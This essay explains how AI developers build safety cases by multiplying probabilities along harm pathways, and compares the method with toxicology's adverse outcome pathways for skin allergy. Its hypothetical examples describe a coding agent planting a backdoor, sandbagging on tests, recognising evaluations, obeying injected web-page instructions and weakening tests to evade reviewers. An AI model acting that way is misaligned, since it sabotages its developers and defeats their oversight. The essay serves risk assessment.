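# Arguing that an AI model is safe from partial evidence along the paths to harm

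## How a path to harm becomes an argument for safety

Before a company releases a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, or puts it to work on the company's own systems, it has to judge whether the model could cause a catastrophe or help someone cause one. The evidence is always partial, because tests cover only some abilities and situations, and there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. The company can organise the evidence by starting from a specific harm and asking what would have to happen first. The result is a *harm pathway*, a causal sequence of conditions leading from the model to that harm. Each condition is a *link*, and the harm follows only if every link holds.

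Four links recur across the paths to harm that worry AI researchers. *Capability* is what the model can do when it, or its user, tries. *Propensity* is how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action in a given setting. *Opportunity* is the access, tools and circumstances that would let an attempt cause harm. *Evasion of oversight* means that no one detects the harmful action in time to stop the harm. When a person misuses the model, the person starts the attempt, and propensity mainly means how likely the model is to comply.

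The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, uses nearly the same list for loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Its three factors are sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity for harm. The report includes oversight evasion among the capabilities. Keeping it as a separate link is useful because whether an action goes unnoticed depends on the monitors as well as the model, and a developer can improve the monitors without changing the model.

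*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes propensity as how often and why a system uses a dangerous ability. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice also has AI providers look beyond capability to a model's propensities and its "affordances", a term close to opportunity. How to combine these factors is less settled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved question how the results of capability tests should feed into broader models of risk.

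### Where safety cases come from

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's example, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million per year. The arguments break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence supports those claims. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

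The practice comes from British heavy industry. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to the nuclear industry in 1965. The judge Lord Cullen illustrated the reasoning behind it in a lecture, *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996), which compared the laws that followed different disasters. In 1862 a broken pump beam blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery in Northumberland, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later new legislation required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. The chemical plant explosion at Flixborough in 1974 and the escape of toxic substances at Seveso, Italy, in 1976 led to much less specific regulations in 1984. These required manufacturers that used certain dangerous substances to prepare a safety case, showing that they had identified the major hazards and had adequate controls. Cullen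 explained that major accidents often result from "the coincidence of a number of factors", and that the same coincidence is unlikely to happen again. A law designed to prevent a repeat of one accident therefore does little to prevent others.

Cullen led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people and destroyed a North Sea oil platform. The first of the inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation, according to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018). The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. They were stricter than the 1984 rules, under which the regulator could demand improvements but did not formally approve a case. Under the new regulations, an offshore operator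 could not lawfully begin operating until the regulator had accepted its case, and it risked prosecution if it later departed from the procedures it had described.

AI developers took up safety cases because nobody could write a reliable rulebook for their products. Buhl and colleagues argue that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, changes too fast and is too poorly understood for a regulator to list the right precautions in advance. The developers hold most of the relevant knowledge, are few in number, and can afford the work. Under a safety case, they choose their own methods but must justify them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described what such a case might contain for advanced AI, and in the same year the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research programme. The AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind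 have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing severe risks.

Safety engineers have doubts about how much of their original method AI safety cases have kept. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its makers took throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the reason to trust it. They argue that AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and report that testers found nothing wrong. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from the University of York, also calls for a broader case, one that covers the whole system and its social and ethical effects. Records of development matter for arguments about paths to harm because what a developer did in training is evidence about the model's propensities, and a company that kept no record of it will struggle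 to reconstruct it just before release. Even in older industries, where safety cases have a long history, Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners believe they do. Some critics think they create false assurance.

### Multiplying the links

Suppose an AI company lets its own coding agent, a model that writes and edits programs with little supervision, work on the company's software. The harm is that within a year the agent plants a backdoor in that software, a hidden way in that bypasses the normal security checks. All figures in this example are invented.

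| Link | Question | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the agent build a working backdoor? | 0.3 | 30% |
| Propensity | If it can, does it try within the year? | 0.05 | 1.5% |
| Opportunity | If it can and does try, has it access to code that matters? | 0.5 | 0.75% |
| Evasion of oversight | If all of that holds, does the backdoor escape detection until too late? | 0.2 | 0.15% |

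Every question after the top one begins with "if", which makes its answer a *conditional probability*: the probability of one thing given that another is true. The usual notation is P(B | A), read as "the probability of B given A". The product rule gives the probability that both hold:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

With more links, the rule repeats, and each new probability assumes that all the earlier links hold. Here the product is 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0015, or 0.15%. Among 10,000 companies in exactly this position, the agent would be capable of the sabotage in 3,000. It would try in 150 of those, and in 75 of those 150 it would also have access that matters. In 15 of those 75, the backdoor would stay hidden long enough to do its harm.

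The "if" is easy to lose when the numbers come from real tests. Imagine that the company's reviewers miss only one ordinary bug in a hundred. It would be tempting to enter 0.01 for the last link, and the risk would drop to 0.0075%, twenty times lower. But that figure describes accidental bugs. The pathway needs the chance of missing a backdoor written by an agent that is skilled enough to build one and is deliberately doing so, which could be much higher. (Links can also depend on one another in ways that are harder to spot.)

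The figures also represent different kinds of uncertainty. The agent either can build a backdoor or can't, so the 0.3 for capability reflects how unsure the assessors are, and better testing could push it close to 0 or 1. The 0.2 for evasion partly reflects chance, such as which reviewer looks at which file.

An agent could also try more than once in a year. Clymer and colleagues treat the case in which a developer withdraws its AI systems as soon as it catches one competent attempt. What matters then is whether an attempt succeeds before any attempt is caught. If the attempts are independent and keep coming, that probability is

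P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

If each attempt has a 4% chance of success and a 16% chance of being caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed, the formula gives 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2, the value in the table. Clymer and colleagues doubt that the attempts are independent, because an agent may learn about the safeguards from attempts that nobody caught. They suggest allowing the agent a generous number of failed practice runs before measuring its success rate.

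Carlsmith (2022) applied the product rule to a much larger question in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splitting the path to a permanent loss of human power to AI by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before. The probabilities were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, and their product is about 5%. With low-end or high-end guesses, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10%. Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers and gave them mainly so that people could say which premise they disagreed with. It seems right to treat the backdoor figures the same way, since multiplying rough estimates doesn't make them more precise.

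### Two forms of argument

A developer can argue that a path cannot lead to harm because a necessary step is missing. It can also concede that every step might occur, but argue that they are unlikely to all occur.

Clymer and colleagues illustrate a missing link with a robber who never steals a diamond. The robber could be an infant who cannot yet walk, someone in jail, or someone who does not steal. The infant corresponds to an *inability argument*, which rules out a harm because the AI model lacks an ability the harm requires. Numerically, one factor is zero or close to it, so the others hardly matter. If a coding agent cannot build a working backdoor, this pathway stays closed even if the agent has full access to the company's code and no supervision.

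Such a conclusion requires strong evidence. For the backdoor, testers following the steps that Clymer and colleagues lay out would list the strategies an agent might use and design safe stand-in tasks that the agent could not fail if it were able to carry out those strategies. They would then show that the agent fails these tasks even after further training on human demonstrations of them. They would also have to argue that this training reliably brings out hidden ability, that the agent will not pick up the skill while in use, and that they are roughly as inventive as the agent or a malicious user. Since no team will think of every strategy, the safety argument is stronger if the agent fails much easier versions of the task than if it only just fails the full version.

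An inability argument fails if the agent completes the task even once, perhaps because someone finds a better prompt or connects it to better tools. It also fails if the agent turns out to have been *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on the test. A third way it can fail is easier to overlook: the agent may be able to cause the harm without the missing ability. For example, an agent that can't write a backdoor might add an outside software package that already contains one. Google DeepMind has used an inability argument for its own models, but Buhl and colleagues expected the first AI safety cases to rely on inability and later ones to need something else, as models acquire the dangerous abilities.

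When a company argues from several doubtful links, each piece of evidence can be weaker, but it needs many more pieces. It needs a defensible claim about each of capability, propensity, opportunity and oversight, assuming in each case that the links before it hold. In return, the case can still hold if one estimate is wrong. If the agent proves fully capable, the 0.3 becomes 1 and the risk rises from 0.15% to 0.5%. If reviewers turn out to be useless against it, the 0.2 becomes 1 and the risk is 0.75%. The largest increase from a single error comes if the agent is certain to try, which raises the risk to 3%. None of these errors makes the harm likely, though whether the resulting risk is acceptable depends on the objective the company set. Anthropic largely argues this way in its risk reports.

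This form of argument fails when there is a *common cause*, one fact that makes several links hold at once. Suppose the company learns that its agent recognised the tests as tests and behaved accordingly. The low estimates of propensity and capability came from those tests, as did the evidence that reviewers catch the agent's attempts. These three grounds for comfort seemed separate, but they all depended on the agent not noticing that it was being tested. The company might now put the four figures at 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to 18%, or 120 times the original estimate.

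### Several pathways

A backdoor can also arrive by other routes. An outsider might hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads while working, and so trick it into planting one. Give that pathway an invented risk of 0.4%. The harm happens if either pathway completes, and the rule that Clymer and colleagues give for "or" is

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

If the two pathways are independent, P(A | not B) equals P(A), and the result is 1 − 0.9985 × 0.996, or about 0.55%. That is almost exactly the sum of 0.15% and 0.4%. Adding is accurate enough for small risks, and it errs on the cautious side because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

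Adding a link to a pathway lowers the estimated probability of harm, unless the link is certain to hold, because the harm then depends on one more condition. Adding a pathway raises the estimate because it gives the harm another way to occur. An assessor can therefore underestimate the risk by counting a condition as necessary when the harm could happen without it, or by leaving out a pathway, which has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Carlsmith acknowledged both problems, noting that extra premises tend to lower the final figure because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, and that the 5% estimate was a lower bound because catastrophe could come without all six premises being true.

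An argument from an absent link must also address every pathway. Proof that the agent never attempts sabotage of its own accord would close the pathway in the table but not the one that uses the web page trick. Proof that the agent cannot get any change into the company's software without a human rewriting it line by line would largely close both.

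## How toxicologists judge a chain of partial evidence

Toxicologists also have to judge chemicals from evidence about the steps that could lead to harm. Tens of thousands of chemicals are in the environment or entering it, and laboratories have put only a small percentage of them through traditional animal tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Adverse Outcome Pathway (AOP) Research Brief*. For many others, the best evidence is a few quick laboratory results, such as a finding that the chemical binds to a certain protein. To work out what such results mean for health, toxicologists use the *adverse outcome pathway*, a standard description of the steps from a molecular event to a health or ecological harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, runs a programme that develops and reviews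 these pathways. It has also based a testing rule on one of them, and regulators can use that rule in place of an animal test.

### The parts of a pathway

A pathway begins with a *molecular initiating event*, a direct interaction between a chemical and a molecule in the body, such as binding to DNA. Radiation or a virus can also start a pathway, so toxicologists use the broader term "stressor". The pathway ends with the *adverse outcome*, an effect that matters to regulators, such as a tumour or a skewed sex ratio in a fish population. The steps between are *key events*. *Developers' Handbook 2.5* (Villeneuve, Meek and colleagues, 2022), the OECD's instructions for writing pathways, defines a key event as a measurable biological change that is essential for the damage to progress. A *key event relationship* links an upstream key event to a downstream one. It describes why the first causes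 the second and how well measuring the first predicts the second.

The EPA compares this to a row of dominoes, in which each falling domino is a key event. The sequence leaves out most of the biology. Villeneuve and colleagues advise developers to pick a small number of events that ordinary laboratories can measure, including, if possible, at least one at each level from molecule to cell, tissue, organ and whole organism.

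Developers describe a pathway without reference to any one chemical. A typical title is "Thyroperoxidase inhibition leading to decreased cognitive function via decreased circulating thyroid hormone concentrations". Any chemical that inhibits the enzyme thyroperoxidase strongly enough should set off the same sequence. Scientists therefore need to establish only once that low thyroid hormone harms the developing brain. For each new chemical, they can then focus on how far along the path it gets. Developers also describe each key event without mentioning the events around it, so that other pathways can reuse the description.

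The EPA stresses that pathways describe only hazard, and that a risk assessment also needs evidence on exposure, which is how much of a chemical people will encounter.

### Three criteria for a pathway

Scientists can propose a pathway long before they have good evidence for it, so Villeneuve and colleagues set out criteria for grading the support as high, moderate or low.

| Criterion | High | Moderate | Low |
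|---|---|---|---|
| Biological plausibility | Scientists understand the mechanism and widely accept it | The link resembles accepted ones, but understanding is incomplete | The two events go together statistically, but nobody knows how they are connected |
| Essentiality | Experiments show that blocking an event prevents or changes later ones | Indirect evidence: when an event gets stronger or weaker, so do later ones | No experiments, or contradictory ones |
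| Empirical agreement | Both events change as expected with many different stressors, with few gaps or conflicts in the data | Evidence from a few stressors, with some conflicts that the study designs can explain | Few or no studies of both events together, or serious conflicts |

Empirical agreement has three parts, which all follow from the idea that the upstream event causes the downstream one. The upstream event should appear at the same dose or a lower one, it should appear earlier, and at any given dose it should affect at least as many animals. The third part holds because every animal that reaches the downstream event must have passed through the upstream one, while some animals will stop there. In one of the handbook's made-up examples, ultraviolet light changes the upstream event in 80% of zebrafish larvae after 48 hours and the downstream event in 22% after 96 hours, which fits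 this pattern. In another, a drug triggers the downstream event in mice at 5 milligrams per kilogram per day but the upstream one only at 45. This reversed order counts against the link but does not refute it, because the method for measuring the upstream event may be less sensitive.

Toxicologists give the most weight to plausibility, then to essentiality, and then to empirical agreement. This is probably because a mechanism gives them reason to expect the link to hold for untested chemicals, whereas a correlation covers only the chemicals in the studies.

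No formula turns these grades into a grade for the whole pathway. Villeneuve and colleagues say a pathway with a poorly supported link can still earn a good overall grade if its mechanism is plausible and strong evidence connects events on either side of that link. They are stricter about scope, so if a single key event occurs only in females, the whole pathway applies only to females. The confidence needed depends on the decision. Choosing which chemicals to test next requires less confidence than deciding how to manage the risk from one of them.

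### What follows when an essential event is absent

If an essential key event does not occur, nothing downstream of it will occur by that pathway. Researchers test whether an event is essential by intervening on it. They might knock out a gene, block a receptor with a drug, or stop the exposure, then see whether the later events fade.

Because the adverse outcome requires every key event on the pathway, it can never be more probable than any one of them:

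P(outcome by this pathway) ≤ P(any one key event)

Strong evidence against one event therefore limits the risk from the whole pathway, even if scientists know little about the other events. An inability argument for an AI model uses the same reasoning.

The inference does not work in reverse, because a key event can occur without leading to harm. The disturbance may be too weak or too short, or the body may compensate for it. The inference also does not rule out other pathways to the same outcome. It requires the event to be absent, which a negative laboratory result cannot guarantee. This limit of negative results explains much about how the OECD tests for skin allergy.

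### From protein binding to skin allergy

A skin sensitiser is a substance that causes an allergic response after repeated contact with the skin. Burden, Sewell and colleagues (2015), in *Adverse Outcome Pathways can drive non-animal approaches for safety assessment*, described the pathway to this allergy as the best defined of all. The OECD's *Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2021), the first edition of Test Guideline 497, divides it into four key events and an outcome:

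1. The chemical forms a lasting bond with proteins in the skin. Sensitisers are usually short of electrons, so they react with electron-rich parts of proteins, especially the amino acids cysteine and lysine. This is the molecular initiating event.
2. Keratinocytes, the main cells of the outer skin, become inflamed and switch on protective genes.
3. Dendritic cells, which present foreign material to the rest of the immune system, become active. Certain marker molecules increase on their surface.
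4. T-cells, the immune cells that respond to this material, multiply.

The adverse outcome is allergic contact dermatitis, an inflamed rash that appears when the skin meets the chemical again.

For years the standard animal method was the local lymph node assay. Researchers apply the chemical to the ears of mice and measure how fast immune cells multiply in the nearby lymph nodes. The result is positive if the rate reaches three times that in untreated control mice. The assay indirectly measures the fourth key event. But regulators wanted a method without animals, and laboratories had developed tests for the first three key events.

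### Two tests out of three

Casati, Asturiol and colleagues explain in *Standardisation and international adoption of defined approaches for skin sensitisation* (2022) that no single laboratory test could replace the mouse test. The OECD combined the laboratory tests in what it calls a *defined approach*, a fixed set of tests with a fixed rule for interpreting them and no room for expert judgement. Each test has a threshold for a positive result and a borderline range around it, where results are too close to the threshold to count as positive or negative.

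| Key event | Test | What it measures | Positive above | Borderline range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein binding | DPRA | Share of two small protein fragments that the chemical uses up | 6.38% | 4.95–8.32% |
| Keratinocyte response | KeratinoSens | Light from skin cells altered to glow when a protective gene pathway switches on | 1.5 times the control | 1.35–1.67 times |
| Dendritic cell activation | h-CLAT | Markers CD86 and CD54 on the surface of human immune cells | CD86: 1.5 times the control; CD54: 2 times | CD86: 1.22–1.84 times; CD54: 1.57–2.55 times |

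In the "2 out of 3" approach, a laboratory starts with any two of these tests. If both are positive, the chemical is classified as a sensitiser, and if both are negative, as a non-sensitiser. If they disagree, the laboratory runs the third test and uses the majority result.

Under the OECD's rule, a chemical that fails to bind to protein in the laboratory still counts as a sensitiser if both cell tests are positive. The rule therefore does not apply essentiality directly. If protein binding is essential, a chemical that does not bind cannot cause the allergy by this pathway, so one reliable negative would be enough to rule that pathway out. The rule makes sense because the binding test misses some chemicals that do bind in real skin, so all three tests are treated as fallible evidence of whether the chemical is a sensitiser.

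To test how well the rule works, an expert group assembled chemicals whose effects were already known. The group could classify 168 of them from mouse studies. The OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) reports that the group also compiled 2,277 results of human patch tests from more than 1,700 publications. About 73% of the usable results were not enough on their own to show whether a chemical was a sensitiser, mainly because researchers had usually tested only one dose. The group could classify 66 chemicals from the human data. The figures below exclude chemicals for which the approach was inconclusive.

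| Comparison | Chemicals | Sensitisers correctly identified | Non-sensitisers correctly identified | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 3, against mouse data | 134 | 89 of 108 (82%) | 22 of 26 (85%) | 84% |
| 2 out of 3, against human data | 55 | 42 of 47 (89%) | 7 of 8 (88%) | 88% |
| Mouse test, against human data | 56 | 44 of 47 (94%) | 2 of 9 (22%) | 58% |

The mouse test detected slightly more of the human sensitisers, but it also flagged seven of the nine chemicals that do not sensitise people. With so few non-sensitisers, one chemical changes the rate by more than ten percentage points, so the 88% and the 22% are both rough estimates.

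A safety argument depends on the verdict "non-sensitiser", for which the approach's record looks weaker. Of the 41 chemicals that it cleared, only 22 were non-sensitisers according to the mouse data. In the comparison with human data, 7 of the 12 it cleared were non-sensitisers. This is partly because the reference set consists mostly of sensitisers. A negative result is far more reassuring when the hazard was unlikely to begin with. If a company tested 1,000 chemicals of which only 200 were sensitisers, the approach would clear about 712 of them, given the error rates from the mouse comparison, and about 677 of those (95%) would be non-sensitisers.

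#### Tests that fail together

A majority rule helps most when the tests make their mistakes on different chemicals. Taken separately, and with every result counted, the binding, keratinocyte and dendritic cell tests identified 70%, 71% and 81% of the mouse-data sensitisers. If their misses were independent, the chance that at least two of the three would catch a sensitiser would be

(0.70 × 0.71) + (0.70 × 0.81) + (0.71 × 0.81) − 2 × (0.70 × 0.71 × 0.81) ≈ 0.83

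The OECD reports a rate of 74%, again counting every result. Against human data, the same calculation predicts 90%, but the reported rate is 83%. The three tests evidently tend to miss the same chemicals.

One common cause is that some chemicals undergo reactions in skin that don't happen in a laboratory dish. Of the 168 chemicals, 29 probably become sensitisers only after air or the body's enzymes alter them, and most laboratory tests reproduce little of this. The approach gave a clear verdict on 23 of these 29 chemicals and missed 4 of the 23.

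Another possible cause is fat-soluble chemicals, which the laboratory tests detected less often. Danish experts suggested that these chemicals dissolve too poorly in the watery test fluids to reach the cells. Later analysis found that most of the missed chemicals had poisoned the cells, and so must have reached them. It also found that the mouse test's false alarms clustered among fat-soluble chemicals, so some of the apparent misses may be errors in the mouse data. Such errors probably don't explain the whole shortfall, since it also appears in the comparison with people.

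Because of these shared failures, combining the tests adds little. When every chemical is classified, the average of the two rates against mouse data is 79% for the combination and 78% for the binding test alone. Against human data, the averages are 83% and 82%. Much of the improvement in the official figures comes from leaving chemicals unclassified when their results are unclear.

### Borderline results

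A result just above a threshold could easily have fallen just below it on another day. The OECD's *Impact of borderline results on the performances of the 2o3 Defined Approach* (2025) sets a range on either side of the threshold within which results count as borderline. It uses data from the studies that originally validated the three tests, in which three to five laboratories each tested the same 24 to 28 chemicals. The range is based on how much repeated runs typically differed within each laboratory, averaged across laboratories.

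A borderline result does not count towards the majority. The chemical can still be classified if the other two tests agree and neither is borderline. Otherwise it is "inconclusive", and the assessor has to look for other evidence, such as clinical reports or data on similar chemicals. For example, a chemical might be clearly positive for protein binding, just over the threshold for keratinocytes, and clearly negative for dendritic cells. A simple majority would classify it as a sensitiser, but under the borderline rule it is inconclusive. However, the expert group let regulators count a borderline positive as a positive if they prefer to be cautious.

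The rule removes some of the worst mistakes. Before the OECD introduced it, the approach had missed nine sensitisers in the human data, and seven of those had a borderline result in at least one test. The approach had also wrongly cleared a few strong sensitisers, and the rule changed all of those results to inconclusive.

The drawback is that many chemicals get no verdict. Borderline results alone left up to 17% undecided. In the OECD document, the figure rises to 34 of 168, or 20%, because the rule also disregards negative dendritic cell results for very fat-soluble chemicals, for which that test is unreliable. Of those 34 chemicals, 27 were sensitisers in mice, almost the same proportion as in the whole set. An assessor can therefore learn practically nothing from an inconclusive result, and it would be a serious mistake to read one as a sign of safety.

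### Pathways with numbers

A yes-or-no verdict is of limited use to a company that wants to know how much of an ingredient it can put in a face cream. The current version of the OECD's *Guideline No. 497* also contains methods for estimating how strong a sensitiser is and for deriving a dose.

One approach estimates how strongly a chemical sensitises by adding up points instead of votes. The binding test and the dendritic cell test each score from 0 to 3, and a computer prediction based on the chemical's structure adds 0 or 1. A total of 6 or 7 indicates a strong sensitiser, 2 to 5 a weaker one, and 0 or 1 a non-sensitiser. With one choice of prediction software, the approach put 71% of 146 chemicals in the same class as the mouse data did, and 68% of 60 chemicals in the same class as the human data did. It never confused a strong sensitiser with a non-sensitiser.

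A fully quantitative pathway would have a *response curve* for each key event relationship, a function that gives the size or probability of the downstream event for any level of the upstream one. If a dose x produces a first event of size f(x), and a first event of size y produces a second of size g(y), then the dose produces a second event of size g(f(x)), and so on down to the adverse outcome. Errors accumulate, so if three roughly proportional curves are each accurate to within a factor of two, the final prediction could be wrong by a factor of eight. Villeneuve and colleagues therefore ask developers to state how precise each relationship is and whether it has been checked in more than one species. A Bayesian network uses probabilities instead of single values, so a measurement of any event can update the estimates for all the others.

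The published methods for skin allergy are less ambitious. SARA-ICE, which the OECD added to the guideline in 2025, estimates the dose that would sensitise 1% of people. Assessors use this dose, called the "point of departure", to work out an acceptable exposure. Unilever's *SARA-ICE defined approach added to OECD skin sensitization guideline* (2025) reports that the method draws on human, mouse and laboratory data for more than 400 chemicals. At the end of 2025 the OECD was also consulting on a method that fits an equation to past data (regression), according to its *Second commenting round on the draft Updated Test Guideline 497* (2025). It adopted that method in 2026. Both methods go from a set of test results to a dose, without a separate curve for each step in the pathway.

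### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to pathways is that biological processes are not linear. A hormone system may compensate for a small disturbance, so an upstream event has no effect until it passes some threshold. Several simultaneous events may also contribute to the harm, so blocking any one of them may not prevent it, which makes it hard to establish that any one is essential. Defenders of pathways concede this. The EPA calls a single pathway "a deliberate simplification" and recommends making predictions from networks of pathways that share key events. Villeneuve and colleagues tell developers to include feedback in the response curve or, if the feedback helps cause the harm, to make it a key event. They also permit branches where several events act together.

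Networks address the complaint about straight lines well, but they only partly address the worry about missing pathways, because a network contains only the pathways that someone has already described. The skin allergy pathway, for example, covers chemicals that form lasting bonds with proteins. The 2023 edition of the OECD guideline cautions that some of the tests may not suit metals, and nickel is one of the most common causes of contact allergy.

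Development is also slow, even for skin allergy, the pathway that scientists understood best. The OECD published that pathway in 2012, convened the expert group on combining the tests in early 2018, and adopted the guideline in June 2021. A method for deriving a dose followed in 2025. Burden and colleagues complained in 2015 that pathways varied widely in detail, that nobody had agreed how much evidence was enough, and that regulators accepted them inconsistently. They suggested using less complete pathways for early screening, such as choosing which candidate drugs to develop, where a mistake does less damage. The OECD's online library lets authors revise their pathways at any time, while reviewers assess a fixed, dated copy.

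Developers may also favour evidence that fits the pathway. They draw the pathway first and then search the literature, and the handbook directs them towards "the data that best inform and support AOPs". As safeguards, developers must report inconsistencies, the suggested table for essentiality has a column for contradictory results, and outside scientists review pathways before the OECD endorses them. The comparison with known chemicals is a stronger safeguard, because the approach can fail this test even if the pathway looks persuasive.

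Even that comparison depends on choices about the data. Only 33 chemicals met the expert group's strict criteria for a non-sensitiser in mice. When analysts relaxed the criteria, the OECD's approaches correctly identified a markedly smaller share of the non-sensitisers. The OECD document treats this as support for the strict criteria, presumably because looser ones admit chemicals that are really sensitisers. But the same pattern would appear if the strict criteria had happened to select the chemicals that the laboratory tests classify well. This concern is somewhat weaker because the group settled on its criteria before anyone ran this analysis.

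### What carries over to AI models

The OECD wrote its guidance for chemicals, and applying it to AI models is an inference. The practice of describing a pathway independently of any one chemical seems easy to adopt. An AI company could describe once how a coding agent would plant a backdoor, with the evidence that each link is necessary, and then assess how far along that path each new model gets. But the company would have to recheck the links more often than a toxicologist does, because human skin reacts to chemicals much as it did ten years ago, while a new AI model may find a way around a step that its predecessors needed.

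Testers could use the idea of essentiality to look for such detours. They could give an agent a harmless stand-in for the sabotage, remove one thing it supposedly needs, and see whether it still succeeds. If it does, perhaps by installing a ready-made backdoor, the thing they removed was not essential.

The rule about incidence gives another check. If an agent completes the whole stand-in task in 30% of attempts but passes the test for a supposedly necessary skill in only 10%, either the skill is unnecessary or the test understates it. Either would undermine an argument that the agent is safe because it lacks that skill.

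A developer could also set borderline ranges, as toxicologists do, by repeating its tests to see how much the scores vary and deciding in advance which scores to treat as inconclusive. That would make it harder to count a narrow failure as a pass when the release date is close. Some chemicals become sensitisers only after contact with air or skin, and an AI model can similarly seem harmless until users give it better tools.

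The expert group could check its rule against 168 chemicals with mouse data and 66 with human data, and so learn how often a clean result was wrong. Nobody has a comparable list of AI models that are known to cause catastrophes, or known not to. Developers can deliberately train a model to have a hidden fault and see whether their tests find it, but such faults may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident.

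The other major difference is that an AI model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. A chemical may dissolve badly or need an enzyme that the dish lacks, but it never reacts differently because it is being tested. Evaluation awareness would be a common cause of error across tests, as in the backdoor example, so a "2 out of 3" rule would add little protection, even if the three tests differed as much in content as the skin allergy tests do.

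## Listing the pathways and dividing them into links

Toxicologists studying skin allergy start with a known harm, but an AI developer first has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Published definitions vary widely. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, while *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example. A model that is safe by Chin's standard could therefore be unsafe by Clymer's. Any threshold also leaves open how to treat faults that fall short of it. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard (a potential source of harm) only when the damage could reach billions of dollars.

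*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) modifies a method that engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. It grades harm on six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, instead of using a single cut-off. One scenario can have a different likelihood at each level. The paper uses nine broad bands for likelihood, the lowest for anything below one in a trillion, because exact figures for unprecedented events would be falsely precise.

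The assessor then describes the system and its deployment. For a coding agent, this includes the tools it can run, the files it can change, and the people and programs that check its work. The assessor must also decide where the system ends. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a coding agent inside a generic AI company and draws the boundary around the company. Its list of losses includes stolen trade secrets and the loss of human control over the company's code. To cover harm to the rest of society, an assessor would have to add a further chain that starts where the paper's chain ends.

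A likelihood also needs a time period. An agent that submits hundreds of changes a week has more chances to plant a backdoor in a year than in a month. But the evidence may not apply for the whole of a long period, because the company may replace the model partway through. A full statement of the backdoor risk might be that, within twelve months and with its current permissions and reviewers, the agent gets a backdoor into released software and attackers use it to cause at least $1 billion of damage.

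### Working forwards and backwards

Once the harm, system and period are fixed, the assessor can look for routes to the harm. *Forward chaining* starts from the model and follows what could happen next. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge, and what its surroundings let it do. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. For example, if the coding agent can edit the company's automated tests, an assessor might notice that the agent could weaken a test that would have caught a later backdoor, even if nobody had thought of the tests as a target.

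In *backward chaining*, an assessor starts from the harm and repeatedly works out what must have happened just before. For a backdoor to reach customers, someone must have merged it into the main code. Before that, a reviewer must have approved it, or the change must have skipped review. The skipped review has nothing to do with the model's abilities, so an assessor who started from the model could easily miss it.

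Forward chaining branches so quickly that nobody can follow every route, while backward chaining finds only routes to harms that the assessor has already named. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using both. They also distinguish harms from competence, where a system succeeds at something people don't want, from harms from incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. A list built around deliberate sabotage would miss an agent that deletes a security check by mistake. They expect competence to cause the larger harms, but warn that the two can combine, as when an agent skilfully carries out a plan whose side effects it doesn't understand.

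### Four ways to map the routes

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the research organisation SaferAI, reviews the standard tools for this work. Four of them are easy to compare using the backdoor case.

A *fault tree* is a diagram of backward chaining. The unwanted event, a backdoor in released software, is at the top. Below it, an AND gate joins conditions that must all hold: a harmful change arises, human review misses it, and automated monitoring misses it. An OR gate joins the ways the harmful change could arise. The agent might write it unprompted, follow instructions hidden in a web page, or install an outside package that already contains it. Analysts look for *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of conditions that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has three, each consisting of one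 origin and both misses. Better human review would make all three less likely, while a defence against instructions hidden in web pages would affect only one.

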